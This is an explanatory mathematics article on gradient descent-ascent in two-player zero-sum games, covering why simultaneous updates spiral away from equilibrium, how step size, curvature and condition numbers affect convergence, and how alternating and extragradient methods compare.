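# Step size, dimension and numerical error in gradient-based learning in zero-sum games

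## What are the players learning, and what counts as success?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Gradient-based learning is one way to play such a game repeatedly. In each round, each player calculates how a small change in its strategy would affect its own payoff, then adjusts its strategy slightly in the direction that increases that payoff. A multiplier called the step size, or learning rate, usually written η, controls how large each adjustment is.

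The theory of these games goes back to 1928, when John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. *The value of random zero-sum games* (Cosson and Massoulié, 2026) explains that once players may randomise, the order in which they commit to their strategies does not affect the value of the game. Methods in which one player descends a gradient while the other climbs it came in the 1950s, and *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (Xue and Bailey, 2026) traces them to Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa. A single learner on a bowl-shaped loss reaches the minimum if its steps are small enough. Two learners with opposed interests have no shared loss to minimise, so they may reach an equilibrium, circle it or drift away from it, depending on the step size, the timing of their moves and the payoffs. Much of the recent interest comes from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of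 neural networks that train against each other.

### Matching pennies and the bilinear game

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret and then reveal their coins. If the faces match, the x-player wins a penny from the y-player; if they differ, the y-player wins one. Suppose the x-player shows heads with probability p and the y-player with probability q. The y-player's average winnings are then

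f(p, q) = −1 + 2p + 2q − 4pq = −4(p − ½)(q − ½).

The x-player wants this number small and the y-player wants it large. At p = q = ½ it is zero, and it stays zero if only one player changes its probability. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. At any other pair, at least one player can gain by changing. If the y-player shows heads more than half the time, the x-player should show more heads. Once it does, the y-player should switch towards tails, and then the x-player should follow. These changes move the pair (p, q) around the centre of the square of possible probabilities. *Differentiable Games* (Grosse, 2022) uses the same game to introduce the rotation that slows gradient methods down in larger games.

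With k strategies a side, the payoff needs a matrix. The general form, which Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, also use, is

f(x, y) = x·Ay + b·x + c·y.

The x-player chooses a vector x to minimise f, and the y-player chooses a vector y to maximise it. A is the k by k payoff matrix, and the linear terms b and c are the parts of the payoff that depend on only one player's strategy. The game is bilinear, meaning that the payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. For now, the entries of x and y can be any real numbers.

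A linear function on an unbounded space has no lowest point unless it is flat. So the x-player can be content only where its gradient, Ay + b, is zero, and the y-player only where Aᵀx + c is zero (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged). A Nash equilibrium (x∗, y∗) is therefore a solution of

Ay∗ + b = 0 and Aᵀx∗ + c = 0.

The x-player's condition determines y∗, and the y-player's condition determines x∗, because each player's gradient depends only on the opponent's strategy. A player already at its equilibrium strategy will therefore leave it if the opponent is not at its own.

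An equilibrium need not exist. If A is zero and b is not, the x-player can lower its cost without limit. According to Xue and Bailey, an equilibrium exists if A is square and invertible, or if both linear terms are zero. When there is an equilibrium, measuring strategies from it (u = x − x∗, v = y − y∗) turns the payoff into u·Av plus a constant. The linear terms therefore affect where the equilibrium is but not how the players move relative to it, so Zhang and Yu drop b and c from their analysis.

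### From probabilities to unconstrained strategies

Nobody can show heads with probability −3, so the unconstrained game needs some justification. Kim and Bailey (2025), in *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, supply it by a substitution. Take an ordinary game in which x and y are lists of k probabilities and the payoff is x·Ay. The last probability is one minus the rest, so one can eliminate it. What remains is a game with k − 1 free numbers per player and a payoff matrix with entries

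Ãᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢₖ − Aₖⱼ + Aₖₖ,

together with linear terms b̃ᵢ = Aᵢₖ − Aₖₖ and c̃ⱼ = Aₖⱼ − Aₖₖ, and a constant Aₖₖ that nobody's choice affects. Matching pennies, whose matrix has −1 on the diagonal and 1 off it, gives Ã = −4, linear terms of 2 and 2, and a constant of −1, which is the formula for f(p, q) again. The same substitution turns a coordination game, in which both players receive the same payoff from their interaction, into another coordination game.

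Removing the requirement that probabilities sum to one produced the linear terms. The requirement that no probability be negative remains. If the equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability, that requirement does not bind there, and Kim and Bailey conclude that the probability game and the unconstrained game have the same solution. Players who start and stay close enough to such an equilibrium never reach a boundary.

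The assumption that an equilibrium uses every action is strong. In *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, Zhou (2026) studied games where each player has n actions and the payoffs are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution. Zhou proved that in large games, about half the actions get zero probability at equilibrium. The number of actions a player uses varies around n/2 with a variance close to n/8, so a player with 100 actions would typically use about 50, give or take three or four. When the distribution is continuous, the chance that an equilibrium uses every action shrinks exponentially with n.

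Despite this, the unconstrained model still applies up to a point, because the unused strategies can drop out of the problem. For random Gaussian payoffs, Cosson and Massoulié note that with probability one both players use the same number of strategies at equilibrium, and that the corresponding square block of the matrix is invertible and determines both players' equilibrium probabilities. Xue and Bailey accordingly argue that once it is clear which strategies are in use, the players behave locally as they would in an unconstrained game with only those strategies. Their argument concerns the late stages of play. The unconstrained model doesn't describe how players find out which strategies to abandon, or what happens when a large swing reduces a probability to zero.

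### Why gradients, and which updates

If both players know A, b and c, they have nothing to learn, because they can compute an equilibrium directly. An unconstrained equilibrium is the solution of two linear systems. For a game on probabilities, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives a linear programme that standard software can solve. It minimises a number λ over probability vectors x, on condition that the expected loss of x is at most λ against each of the opponent's pure strategies. But the programme needs the whole matrix as input, and *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) points out that in many applications an agent knows neither the payoff matrix nor its opponent's strategy. The x-player often does see its own gradient, the vector Ay + b, but cannot recover A, y and b separately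 from it.

Gradient descent-ascent, or GDA, needs only that. In simultaneous GDA both players update from the same old pair of strategies:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(Ayₜ + b)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(Aᵀxₜ + c)

In alternating GDA the x-player moves first, exactly as before, and the y-player responds to the new strategy:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(Aᵀxₜ₊₁ + c)

The update rules for simultaneous and alternating GDA differ by one subscript. Take f = xy, with one number per player, start at x = 1 and y = 0, and use η = ½. After one step both rules give (1, ½). After two, simultaneous GDA has reached (¾, 1) and alternating GDA (¾, ⅞). This small difference changes the long-run behavior. Simultaneous players with a fixed step spiral outward forever, whereas Bailey and colleagues proved that alternating players keep cycling within bounds if the step is small enough.

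### Convergence and regret

Whether players who cycle within bounds have learned the equilibrium depends on which kind of convergence counts as success. In last-iterate convergence, the most recent strategies approach an equilibrium, while in time-average convergence, the mean of all strategies played so far does.

If a point goes round a circle at constant speed, with the equilibrium at the centre, it never gets closer to the equilibrium, but its average position does. Each full turn averages exactly to the centre, and the unfinished part of the current turn counts for less as the total time grows. On a circle of radius one, at a speed of one radian per unit of time, the average after time T lies within 2/T of the centre. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the strategies in a game with one number per player move in this way. Kim and Bailey note that they then obey the same equations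 as a weight on a frictionless spring, with one player's strategy as the position and the other's as the momentum.

Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium can use the average strategy and ignore the individual iterates. But averaging is cumbersome for neural networks, as *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes, and a player who bears the result of every round will care about the strategy used in each one. The last iterate can also be strictly harder to control. Under bandit feedback, players see only the payoffs of the actions they sampled. According to earlier results reviewed in the same paper, the best achievable error after t rounds then falls like 1/√t for the average, but only like 1/∛t, in expectation, for the last iterate. When players can also observe each other's actions, the paper's own algorithm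 achieves the faster rate for the last iterate, apart from the dependence on dimension. *The Harder Path* (2026) defines a weaker goal, output convergence, which requires an algorithm to output strategies that approach equilibrium but not to play them.

Proofs about the time average usually go through regret: a player's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Measured against one particular fixed strategy x, the x-player's regret after T rounds is

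Σ f(xₜ, yₜ) − Σ f(x, yₜ).

The y-player's regret against a fixed strategy y has a matching expression, and adding the two cancels the terms f(xₜ, yₜ). Because f is linear in each player's strategy, up to a constant, the sum equals T(f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ)), where x̄ and ȳ are the time averages. If the strategies come from a bounded set and both players' regrets grow more slowly than T, then in the limit neither player can gain by deviating from the averages. This argument doesn't constrain the latest strategies, so regret can grow slowly even while the strategies keep cycling.

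When strategies are unbounded, there is rarely a best fixed strategy, because the loss of a fixed strategy x is linear in x and choosing larger x can usually lower it without limit. Bailey and colleagues therefore measure regret against any given fixed strategy. In alternating play, they also count each of the opponent's strategies twice, because the player faces it both before and after updating.

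### The planar games inside A

The one-number game f = xy contains most of the general case. Any square matrix has a singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁, …, σₖ, the singular values of A. Measure x − x∗ along the columns of U and call the coordinates rᵢ; measure y − y∗ along the columns of V and call them sᵢ. The payoff becomes, up to a constant,

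σ₁r₁s₁ + σ₂r₂s₂ + … + σₖrₖsₖ,

and simultaneous GDA becomes

rᵢ ← rᵢ − ησᵢsᵢ and sᵢ ← sᵢ + ησᵢrᵢ.

Each pair of coordinates evolves independently of the others, so the game with k strategies splits into k separate games, each on its own plane with an effective step of ησᵢ. Alternating GDA splits the same way. The players don't need to know about the split, because the rotation changes only how an observer describes their moves. Rotations preserve length, so distances from equilibrium stay the same.

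The matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it has singular values 3 and 1. A player moves in the plane with σ = 3 when it raises both its entries together, and in the plane with σ = 1 when it raises one and lowers the other. The same step size η acts three times as strongly in the first plane as in the second, so a step that suits the plane with σ = 1 may be too long for the plane with σ = 3. Limits on η therefore often involve the largest singular value, written ‖A‖. If a singular value is zero, neither player moves in the corresponding plane, and every point in that plane is an equilibrium.

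Singular values depend on the choice of coordinates. Matching pennies has a singular value of 4 in terms of p and q, but 2 if we measure distances between the full probability vectors (p, 1 − p), because changing p moves both entries. A step-size limit calculated in one set of coordinates is therefore off by a factor of two in the other.

Each step multiplies the vector of distances from equilibrium by a fixed matrix, the update matrix M, whose eigenvalues determine what happens over many steps. A complex eigenvalue λ corresponds to a motion that rotates by a fixed angle at each step while its size changes by a factor of |λ|, the modulus. After t steps, the size has changed by a factor of |λ|ᵗ. Over a thousand steps, a modulus of 1.01 multiplies the distance by about 21,000, and a modulus of 0.99 cuts it to less than a twenty-thousandth. Zhang and Yu build their analysis on the standard test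 that the strategies converge from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues have modulus below one. Even when this condition holds, the distance can rise for a while first if the eigenvectors are not at right angles.

### Condition numbers

The equilibrium conditions are linear equations, and some linear equations are treacherous. Moler (2017), in *What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?*, gives this pair:

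4.1y₁ + 2.8y₂ = 4.1

9.7y₁ + 6.6y₂ = 9.7

The solution is (1, 0). If the first right-hand side changes from 4.10 to 4.11, the solution becomes (0.34, 0.97). A change of about a tenth of a per cent in the data has moved the solution by more than its original length. This happens because the two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves their intersection a long way. If we read the right-hand sides as −b, the solution is the y-player's equilibrium strategy in a game, and a change of 0.01 in one linear cost moves that strategy just as far.

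The condition number of a matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector divided by the smallest, or the largest singular value over the smallest. A relative error in the right-hand side can grow by up to the condition number in the solution, though many errors grow less. The condition number is about 1,623 for Moler's matrix, one for a rotation, and infinite for a matrix with no inverse. *What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) defines it more generally, for a problem together with its data, so a single matrix can have several condition numbers depending on what one computes from it.

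The literature on learning in games uses "condition number" for three different ratios, and a result about one is easily misapplied to another. The payoff condition number is the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest nonzero one. It measures how unequal the planar games are. The curvature condition number applies to games whose payoff is also curved in each player's own strategy. Grosse defines it as L/μ, where the smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradients can change and the strong-convexity constant μ is a lower bound on the curvature. In a bilinear game μ is zero, so a convergence rate in terms of L/μ gives no guarantee. The recovery condition number is that of the linear system Kim and Bailey build from the players' recorded moves to compute an equilibrium directly.

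A game can have a good payoff condition number and a bad recovery condition number. If A is the identity matrix, the payoff condition number is one, the best possible. But a run of alternating GDA then stays in a single plane of the players' joint strategy space, so it gives at most two independent equations of the kind that Kim and Bailey use to find x∗ and y∗ together. With two or more strategies per player, there are at least four unknowns, so the system has no unique solution and its recovery condition number is infinite. The time average of the same run still converges to the equilibrium if the step size is small enough.

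## Why does simultaneous gradient descent-ascent spiral outward?

Because the game splits into separate planes, it is enough to follow the players in one of them. Take a plane with singular value σ > 0, and let x and y be the two players' coordinates in it, measured from equilibrium. The payoff is σxy, and one round of simultaneous GDA gives

x′ = x − ησy and y′ = y + ησx.

Squaring both and adding gives

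x′² + y′² = (x² − 2ησxy + η²σ²y²) + (y² + 2ησxy + η²σ²x²) = (1 + η²σ²)(x² + y²).

The terms in xy cancel because one player descends the payoff while the other climbs it, so every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by exactly 1 + η²σ². Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove this for σ = 1 in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. The factor exceeds one for every positive η, so no constant step size converges unless the players start at the equilibrium.

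With η = σ = 1, players starting at (1, 0) move to (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2), (−4, 0), (−4, −4), (0, −8), (8, −8) and (16, 0). After eight steps, they have circled the equilibrium once and are sixteen times as far from it as when they started.

The update matrix M has ones on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries −ησ and ησ. Its eigenvalues are 1 ± iησ, with modulus √(1 + η²σ²), so each step rotates the pair by an angle of arctan(ησ) and multiplies its distance from equilibrium by that modulus. The growth is the same in every direction and at every step because M is a rotation multiplied by a scalar.

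Slowing down only one player makes the spiral elliptical, but it still grows. If the x-player uses step size η₁ and the y-player η₂, the same cancellation occurs in x²/η₁ + y²/η₂, and each round multiplies that quantity by 1 + η₁η₂σ². Shugart and Altschuler reach the same conclusion in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) from the eigenvalues, whose modulus can't fall below one for any pair of constant steps.

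Researchers have known about this outward spiral for decades. Shugart and Altschuler date the conventional wisdom to the 1970s, when Galina Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method, a modification of GDA with a look-ahead step. According to Bailey and colleagues, James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras gave the first formal proof for a wider class of learning rules in 2018.

### How much a smaller step helps

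Over t steps the distance grows by a factor of (1 + η²σ²)^(t/2). For σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 145 after 1,000 steps. At η = 0.01 the distance grows by only 5% over the same 1,000 steps, so someone running a short experiment could easily mistake the result for a stable cycle. At η = 1 it grows 1,024-fold in 20 steps.

Comparing runs by their number of steps flatters the small ones, however, because players with a tenth of the step size also do about a tenth of the moving. After 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 the players have gone round the equilibrium almost 16 times, while at η = 0.01 they have gone round about 1.6 times. A fairer comparison holds the elapsed time ηt fixed. Since log(1 + η²σ²) is close to η²σ² when ησ is small, the growth is then roughly

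exp(ησ² · ηt / 2).

For σ = 1 and an elapsed time of 100, the figures are as follows.

| Step size η | Steps taken | Growth in distance | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The approximation is inaccurate at η = 1 but accurate for η ≤ 0.1. Halving a small step halves the growth exponent for a given elapsed time but requires twice as many rounds. A small enough step can make the growth over any fixed period arbitrarily small, but no step size turns it into shrinkage.

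When a single learner descends a bowl-shaped loss, each step has a component towards the minimum. This component brings the learner closer by an amount proportional to η, while the overshoot is proportional to η², so the learner makes progress if η is small enough. In the game σxy, the step has no component towards the equilibrium, so nothing offsets the overshoot.

### The circle and its tangent

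What remains as η goes to zero is a motion in continuous time, with

dx/ds = −σy and dy/ds = σx,

where s is the elapsed time. The rate of change of x² + y² is −2σxy + 2σxy = 0, so the players stay on a circle around the equilibrium. They go round it at a constant angular speed σ and complete a lap in time 2π/σ.

A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equations. Its kinetic energy is greatest as it passes the middle, and the energy stored in the spring is greatest at either end, but the total stays constant. In the game, x is farthest from its equilibrium value when y is at its own, and a quarter of a lap later the reverse is true. The squared distance from the equilibrium corresponds to the spring's total energy.

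Physicists call a system Hamiltonian if a single energy function H generates its motion through the equations dq/ds = ∂H/∂p and dp/ds = −∂H/∂q, where q is a position and p is a momentum. Here the energy function is H = ½σ(x² + y²), with y as the position and x as the momentum. In *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) showed that this structure is not limited to the simplest game. They studied follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which each player picks the strategy with the highest cumulative payoff after subtracting a penalty that keeps the choice from changing abruptly. They proved that in continuous time every rule in the family gives a Hamiltonian system, even if the players use different penalties. The orbits need not be circles, and the energy is then a different function of the players' accumulated payoffs.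 Josef Hofbauer had found the connection in 1996 for a special case, replicator dynamics, which is a standard model of evolution in games.

With several planes, each pair of coordinates goes round its own circle at its own speed. The whole motion repeats after one slow lap if the speeds are 3 and 1, but never repeats exactly if they are 1 and √2. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every continuous-time path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This result covers such cases. They proved it by showing that the motion preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a cloud of starting points can't collapse onto an equilibrium, and that a constant of motion keeps the players' path from escaping.

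The extra energy comes from approximating a curve with discrete steps, since a computer can't follow it continuously. The simplest approximation is the explicit Euler method, which keeps the velocity from the start of each short interval and moves in a straight line until the interval ends. Applying this method to the equations above with an interval of η gives simultaneous GDA exactly.

On a circle, the velocity points along the tangent, at right angles to the radius. A step from radius r follows this tangent for a length ησr, so by Pythagoras the new squared distance from the center is r² + η²σ²r². Any nonzero step, however short, therefore ends outside the circle. Bailey and colleagues present this argument as a proof by picture.

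One can also see how much each step gets wrong. After a time η, the true motion would take x to x cos(ησ) − y sin(ησ), which for small steps is approximately

x − ησy − ½η²σ²x.

Simultaneous GDA includes the first two terms but omits the third, which pulls x back towards the centre, and the matching term for y. Each step therefore leaves the radius too large by a fraction of about ½η²σ². A unit of elapsed time contains 1/η steps, so these errors add up to ½ησ² per unit time, the growth rate in the exponential above.

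The same argument applies to orbits that aren't circles. Bailey and Piliouras consider any continuous motion that conserves an energy whose low-energy regions are convex, meaning that they have no dents. The players move along the boundary of such a region. At each point of the boundary, a flat surface touches the region without cutting into it, and a step along the velocity can't cross to the inner side. An Euler step therefore never lowers the energy, and raises it if the boundary has no flat parts. This is why other learning rules in the family also diverge from equilibrium, including multiplicative weights, where players raise the probability of an action exponentially with its accumulated payoff.

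Alternating GDA, in which the players update in turn, also approximates the same continuous motion, and its errors do not accumulate if the step is small enough.

### Averaging does not rescue a constant step

The average of a steady circular motion approaches the centre, so one might hope that averaging would also cope with a slow spiral. Adding up the x-player's updates over T rounds gives x_T − x₀ = −ησ(y₀ + … + y_{T−1}), and dividing by ηT gives

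σȳ = −(x_T − x₀)/(ηT).

The left-hand side is the x-player's gradient against the opponent's average strategy. This gradient would be zero at equilibrium, so its size is a residual that measures how far the average is from satisfying the equilibrium condition. The residual equals the straight-line distance between the x-player's first and last strategies, divided by ηT. The y-player's updates give the same relation for x̄.

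Xue and Bailey use the continuous-time version of this identity to prove that the average converges to the equilibrium. The players stay within a bounded region, so the distance between their starting and final positions stays bounded while the denominator keeps growing. Under simultaneous GDA with a constant step, that distance grows exponentially, which is faster than the denominator ηT grows. Gidel and colleagues find that for σ = 1 the squared distance of the average from equilibrium grows like (1 + η²)ᵗ/(η²t²).

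At first, dividing by the number of steps outweighs the growth of the spiral, so the average moves toward equilibrium and an early check would wrongly suggest that the method is working. With σ = 1, η = 0.1 and a start at distance one, the average is about 0.12 from equilibrium after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 1.44 away, farther than the players were at the start, and after 2,000 steps it is about 105 away.

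Players who know in advance how long they will play can take advantage of this early phase. When σ = 1, they can set η = 1/√T. Their distance from equilibrium then grows by a factor of at most √e ≈ 1.65 over the T rounds, so their final point is at most 2.65 times the starting distance from their initial point. Dividing by ηT = √T puts the average at most 2.65/√T times the starting distance from equilibrium. For 10,000 rounds, the step is 0.01 and the bound is 0.027. If the players continue past T rounds with the same step, the average eventually diverges, as it does with any fixed step.

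### Shrinking the steps over time

When the length of play is unknown, the usual remedy is to decrease the step size over time. If both players use step ηₜ in round t, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + ηₜ²σ² in that round. The product of these factors is finite exactly when the sum of the squared steps is finite, and the distance then grows by a factor of at most exp(½σ² Σηₜ²). But each factor is at least one, so the distance never falls.

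The steps 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … have squares with a finite sum. For σ = 1, players who start at distance one and use these steps drift out towards a circle of radius 1.92 but stay inside it. They keep circling forever because the steps have an infinite sum, but each further lap multiplies the total number of rounds by about 535. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, describe this behavior for GDA with vanishing steps on the game xy: the players spiral out to a periodic orbit whose size depends on where they began. This limiting orbit exists only if the squared steps have a finite sum, because otherwise the product of the per-round growth factors diverges. Steps of 1/√t also vanish, but after T rounds the distance from equilibrium is √(T + 1) times the starting distance, which grows without limit.

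If the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite, as with 1/t², the players converge to a point that is no closer to equilibrium than where they started.

Shrinking steps can help the average more than the last iterate. The earlier identity still holds if we weight each strategy by the size of the step taken from it. The residual of the weighted average is then the distance between the first and last iterates divided by the sum of the step sizes. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum but the step sizes do not, the distance stays bounded while the sum of the step sizes grows, so the weighted average converges. But convergence can be slow. With step sizes of t^(−3/4), the sum grows like the fourth root of T, so reducing the residual tenfold takes about ten thousand times as many rounds.

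Steps proportional to 1/√t, which Bailey and colleagues describe as the most common choice, are the borderline case for convergence of the weighted average. With steps c/√t, the distance from equilibrium grows like T^(c²σ²/2), while the sum of the steps grows like √T. The weighted average therefore converges if cσ is below one and diverges if it is above one. If cσ = 1, it keeps circling the equilibrium at about half the starting distance. Xue and Bailey note that the familiar guarantee for decaying steps, that the average error falls like 1/√T, applies to constrained games, where the boundary limits how far a player can move.

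Shrinking the two players' steps on different schedules doesn't make every starting point converge to equilibrium if no step is negative. The argument about distance doesn't prove this, because with unequal steps αₜ and βₜ the distance to equilibrium can fall in some rounds. Shugart and Altschuler use area instead. One round of the game xy multiplies the area of any patch of starting points by the determinant of the update matrix, 1 + αₜβₜ, which is at least one when neither step is negative. The area would have to shrink to zero if every starting point converged, so some starting points don't. Shugart and Altschuler extend the result to every bilinear game with a nonzero A, so a schedule that converges from every starting point must include negative steps for at least one player.

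### From one plane to the whole matrix

In a game with k strategies a side, each plane has its own growth factor. If dᵢ is the starting distance in the plane with singular value σᵢ, the squared distance from equilibrium after t steps of constant size is

d₁²(1 + η²σ₁²)ᵗ + … + dₖ²(1 + η²σₖ²)ᵗ.

The term with the largest singular value grows fastest, so it eventually exceeds the sum of the others unless it starts at exactly zero. The earlier matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it has singular values 3 and 1. If η = 0.1 and the players start at distance 1 in the plane with σ = 1 and 0.01 in the plane with σ = 3, the first distance remains larger for about 120 steps. After 200 steps, the first distance is 2.7 and the second is 55, and each player's two entries rise and fall almost together.

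*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the long-run growth factor of the squared distance as 1 + η²‖A‖² per step, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. Gidel and colleagues use the smallest singular value instead, which gives only a lower bound on the growth unless all the singular values are equal. In a typical run, the factor starts between these two values and rises towards the larger.

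The same term appears in games that are not purely bilinear. In *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, Wang and Chizat (2023) expand the squared modulus of the eigenvalues for games with slight curvature and find η²σᵢ² in each plane. The curvature outweighs this term only if the step size is very small.

For small steps the growth rate is proportional to σ², so the iterates diverge about nine times as fast in a plane with three times the singular value. At η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows tenfold in about 463 steps when σ = 1 and in about 53 when σ = 3. To slow divergence in the σ = 3 plane to the rate the σ = 1 plane has at η = 0.1, the players would have to cut η to a third of that value, and the iterates in the σ = 1 plane would then rotate a third as fast.

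## When does a smaller step size restore convergence?

In the game σxy, no part of a gradient step points towards the equilibrium, so a smaller step only slows the outward spiral. This changes if each player's payoff is also curved in its own strategy. Take

f(x, y) = σxy + ½μx² − ½μy²,

with μ > 0. The equilibrium is still at zero, but each player now has a reason to return there whatever the opponent does. One round of simultaneous GDA gives

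x′ = (1 − ημ)x − ησy and y′ = (1 − ημ)y + ησx.

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel as before, and

x′² + y′² = [1 − 2ημ + η²(μ² + σ²)](x² + y²).

The term −2ημ is the pull of the curvature towards the equilibrium, and the last term in the bracket is the overshoot. As with a single learner, the pull wins when η is small. The bracket is below one, and the players converge, exactly when

η < 2μ/(μ² + σ²).

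For σ = 1, the limit is about 0.198 when μ = 0.1 and about 0.02 when μ = 0.01. The table gives the distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps, as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Step size η | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 4.8 × 10⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.0069 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A step size of 0.1 works well in the game with μ = 0.1 but diverges in the one with μ = 0.01. A step size far below the convergence limit makes progress slow because the players barely move in each iteration. The best constant step size is half the limit.

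### Why weak curvature is worse in a game

A single learner that minimises ½μx² multiplies x by 1 − ημ at each step, so it converges when the step size η is below 2/μ. That limit is 20 for μ = 0.1 and 200 for μ = 0.01. Weak curvature slows the learner but doesn't require a smaller step size. If the loss has several variables, the one with the sharpest curvature sets the limit.

In the game, the step size limit equals the single learner's limit divided by 1 + (σ/μ)². It peaks at 1/σ when μ = σ and falls to zero as the curvature μ weakens further. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) prove more generally that if the linearised motion near an equilibrium has eigenvalues with real part −a and imaginary part b, the step size must be below 2a/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue. With a fixed, the limit shrinks as the inverse square of b/a, the ratio of rotation to damping.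 Ordinary minimisation avoids this because its matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real.

The eigenvalues of the update matrix, 1 − ημ ± iησ, show the same thing geometrically. They start at 1 when η = 0 and move away in straight lines as η grows. Without curvature (μ = 0), the lines are vertical and tangent to the unit circle, so they never enter it. Curvature tilts the lines inward, so they pass through the circle before leaving it, and the stretch inside is shorter when the curvature is weaker.

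When each player has k strategies and the curvature μ is the same in every direction, the game still splits into planes. The step size must be below 2μ/(μ² + ‖A‖²), the limit for the plane with the largest singular value, ‖A‖. For singular values 3 and 1 and μ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.022.

### How many steps convergence takes

The example is a strongly convex-strongly concave game, meaning that the payoff f is strongly convex in x for every fixed y, and −f is strongly convex in y for every fixed x. A function is μ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. If the gradients are also smooth, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

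Convergence rates for this class depend on the curvature condition number κ = L/μ, where L depends on both the curvature and the coupling between the players. In the example, κ = σ/μ when σ ≥ μ, so κ is 10 and 100 in the two cases above.

At the best constant step size, simultaneous GDA multiplies the squared distance by σ²/(μ² + σ²) per round, so the number of steps grows like κ². Alternating GDA and extragradient need far fewer steps. In extragradient, both players compute where a GDA step would take them, then move from their original position using the gradients at that point. The last two columns of this table give the number of steps needed to reduce the distance tenfold in the example with σ = 1, using the best step size for simultaneous GDA and η = ½ for the others.

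| Rule | Worst-case growth in steps | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | κ² | 463 | 46,000 |
| Alternating GDA | κ near equilibrium; at most κ^1.5 from any start | 45 | 459 |
| Extragradient | κ | 13 | 21 |

*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, by Guodong Zhang and colleagues, proves that near equilibrium, simultaneous GDA with η = μ/(2L²) multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 1 − 1/(4κ²) per step in the long run, while alternating GDA with η = 1/(2L) multiplies it by about 1 − 1/(2κ). Alternating GDA converges faster because it uses a larger step. In the example at η = ½, its eigenvalues have modulus 1 − ημ, with no η²σ² overshoot term for the curvature to offset.

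These are local results. They hold for players who start close enough to the equilibrium, or for quadratic games, where the linearisation is exact everywhere. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove rates from any starting point. They separate the x-player's own condition number κₓ, the y-player's κᵧ, and a coupling number κₓᵧ, which is the strength of the coupling divided by the geometric mean of the two players' curvature constants. Apart from a factor of log(1/ε) for a target accuracy ε, the number of steps grows like

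- κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ² for simultaneous GDA
- at most κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ(√κₓ + √κᵧ) for alternating GDA
- at least κₓ + κᵧ + κₓᵧ for extragradient, in the worst case.

If all three numbers equal κ, the exponents are 2, 1.5 and 1. Only the coupling number is squared for simultaneous GDA, so its slowness comes from rotation.

The exponent of 2 cannot be improved, because Lee and colleagues construct a game with three variables per player in which no pair of constant step sizes does better. The exponent of 1.5 for alternating GDA is only an upper bound. They suspect that some non-quadratic game forces alternating GDA to take more than order κ iterations, but they have not found one. Guodong Zhang and colleagues give evidence against this for games in which the players interact only through a bilinear term. Their computer-generated certificates show the number of iterations growing in proportion to κ from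 any starting point.

*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) notes that extragradient achieves order κ, the best possible for any method that uses only gradients. That is the worst case, and extragradient does much better on the example. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2019) analyses this game with σ = 1 and finds that extragradient removes roughly 1/64 of the squared distance to the equilibrium per step, however weak the curvature is. The look-ahead turns rotation into a pull towards the equilibrium. The worst case arises when some directions have weak curvature and no rotation, while others force the step size down to about 1/L.

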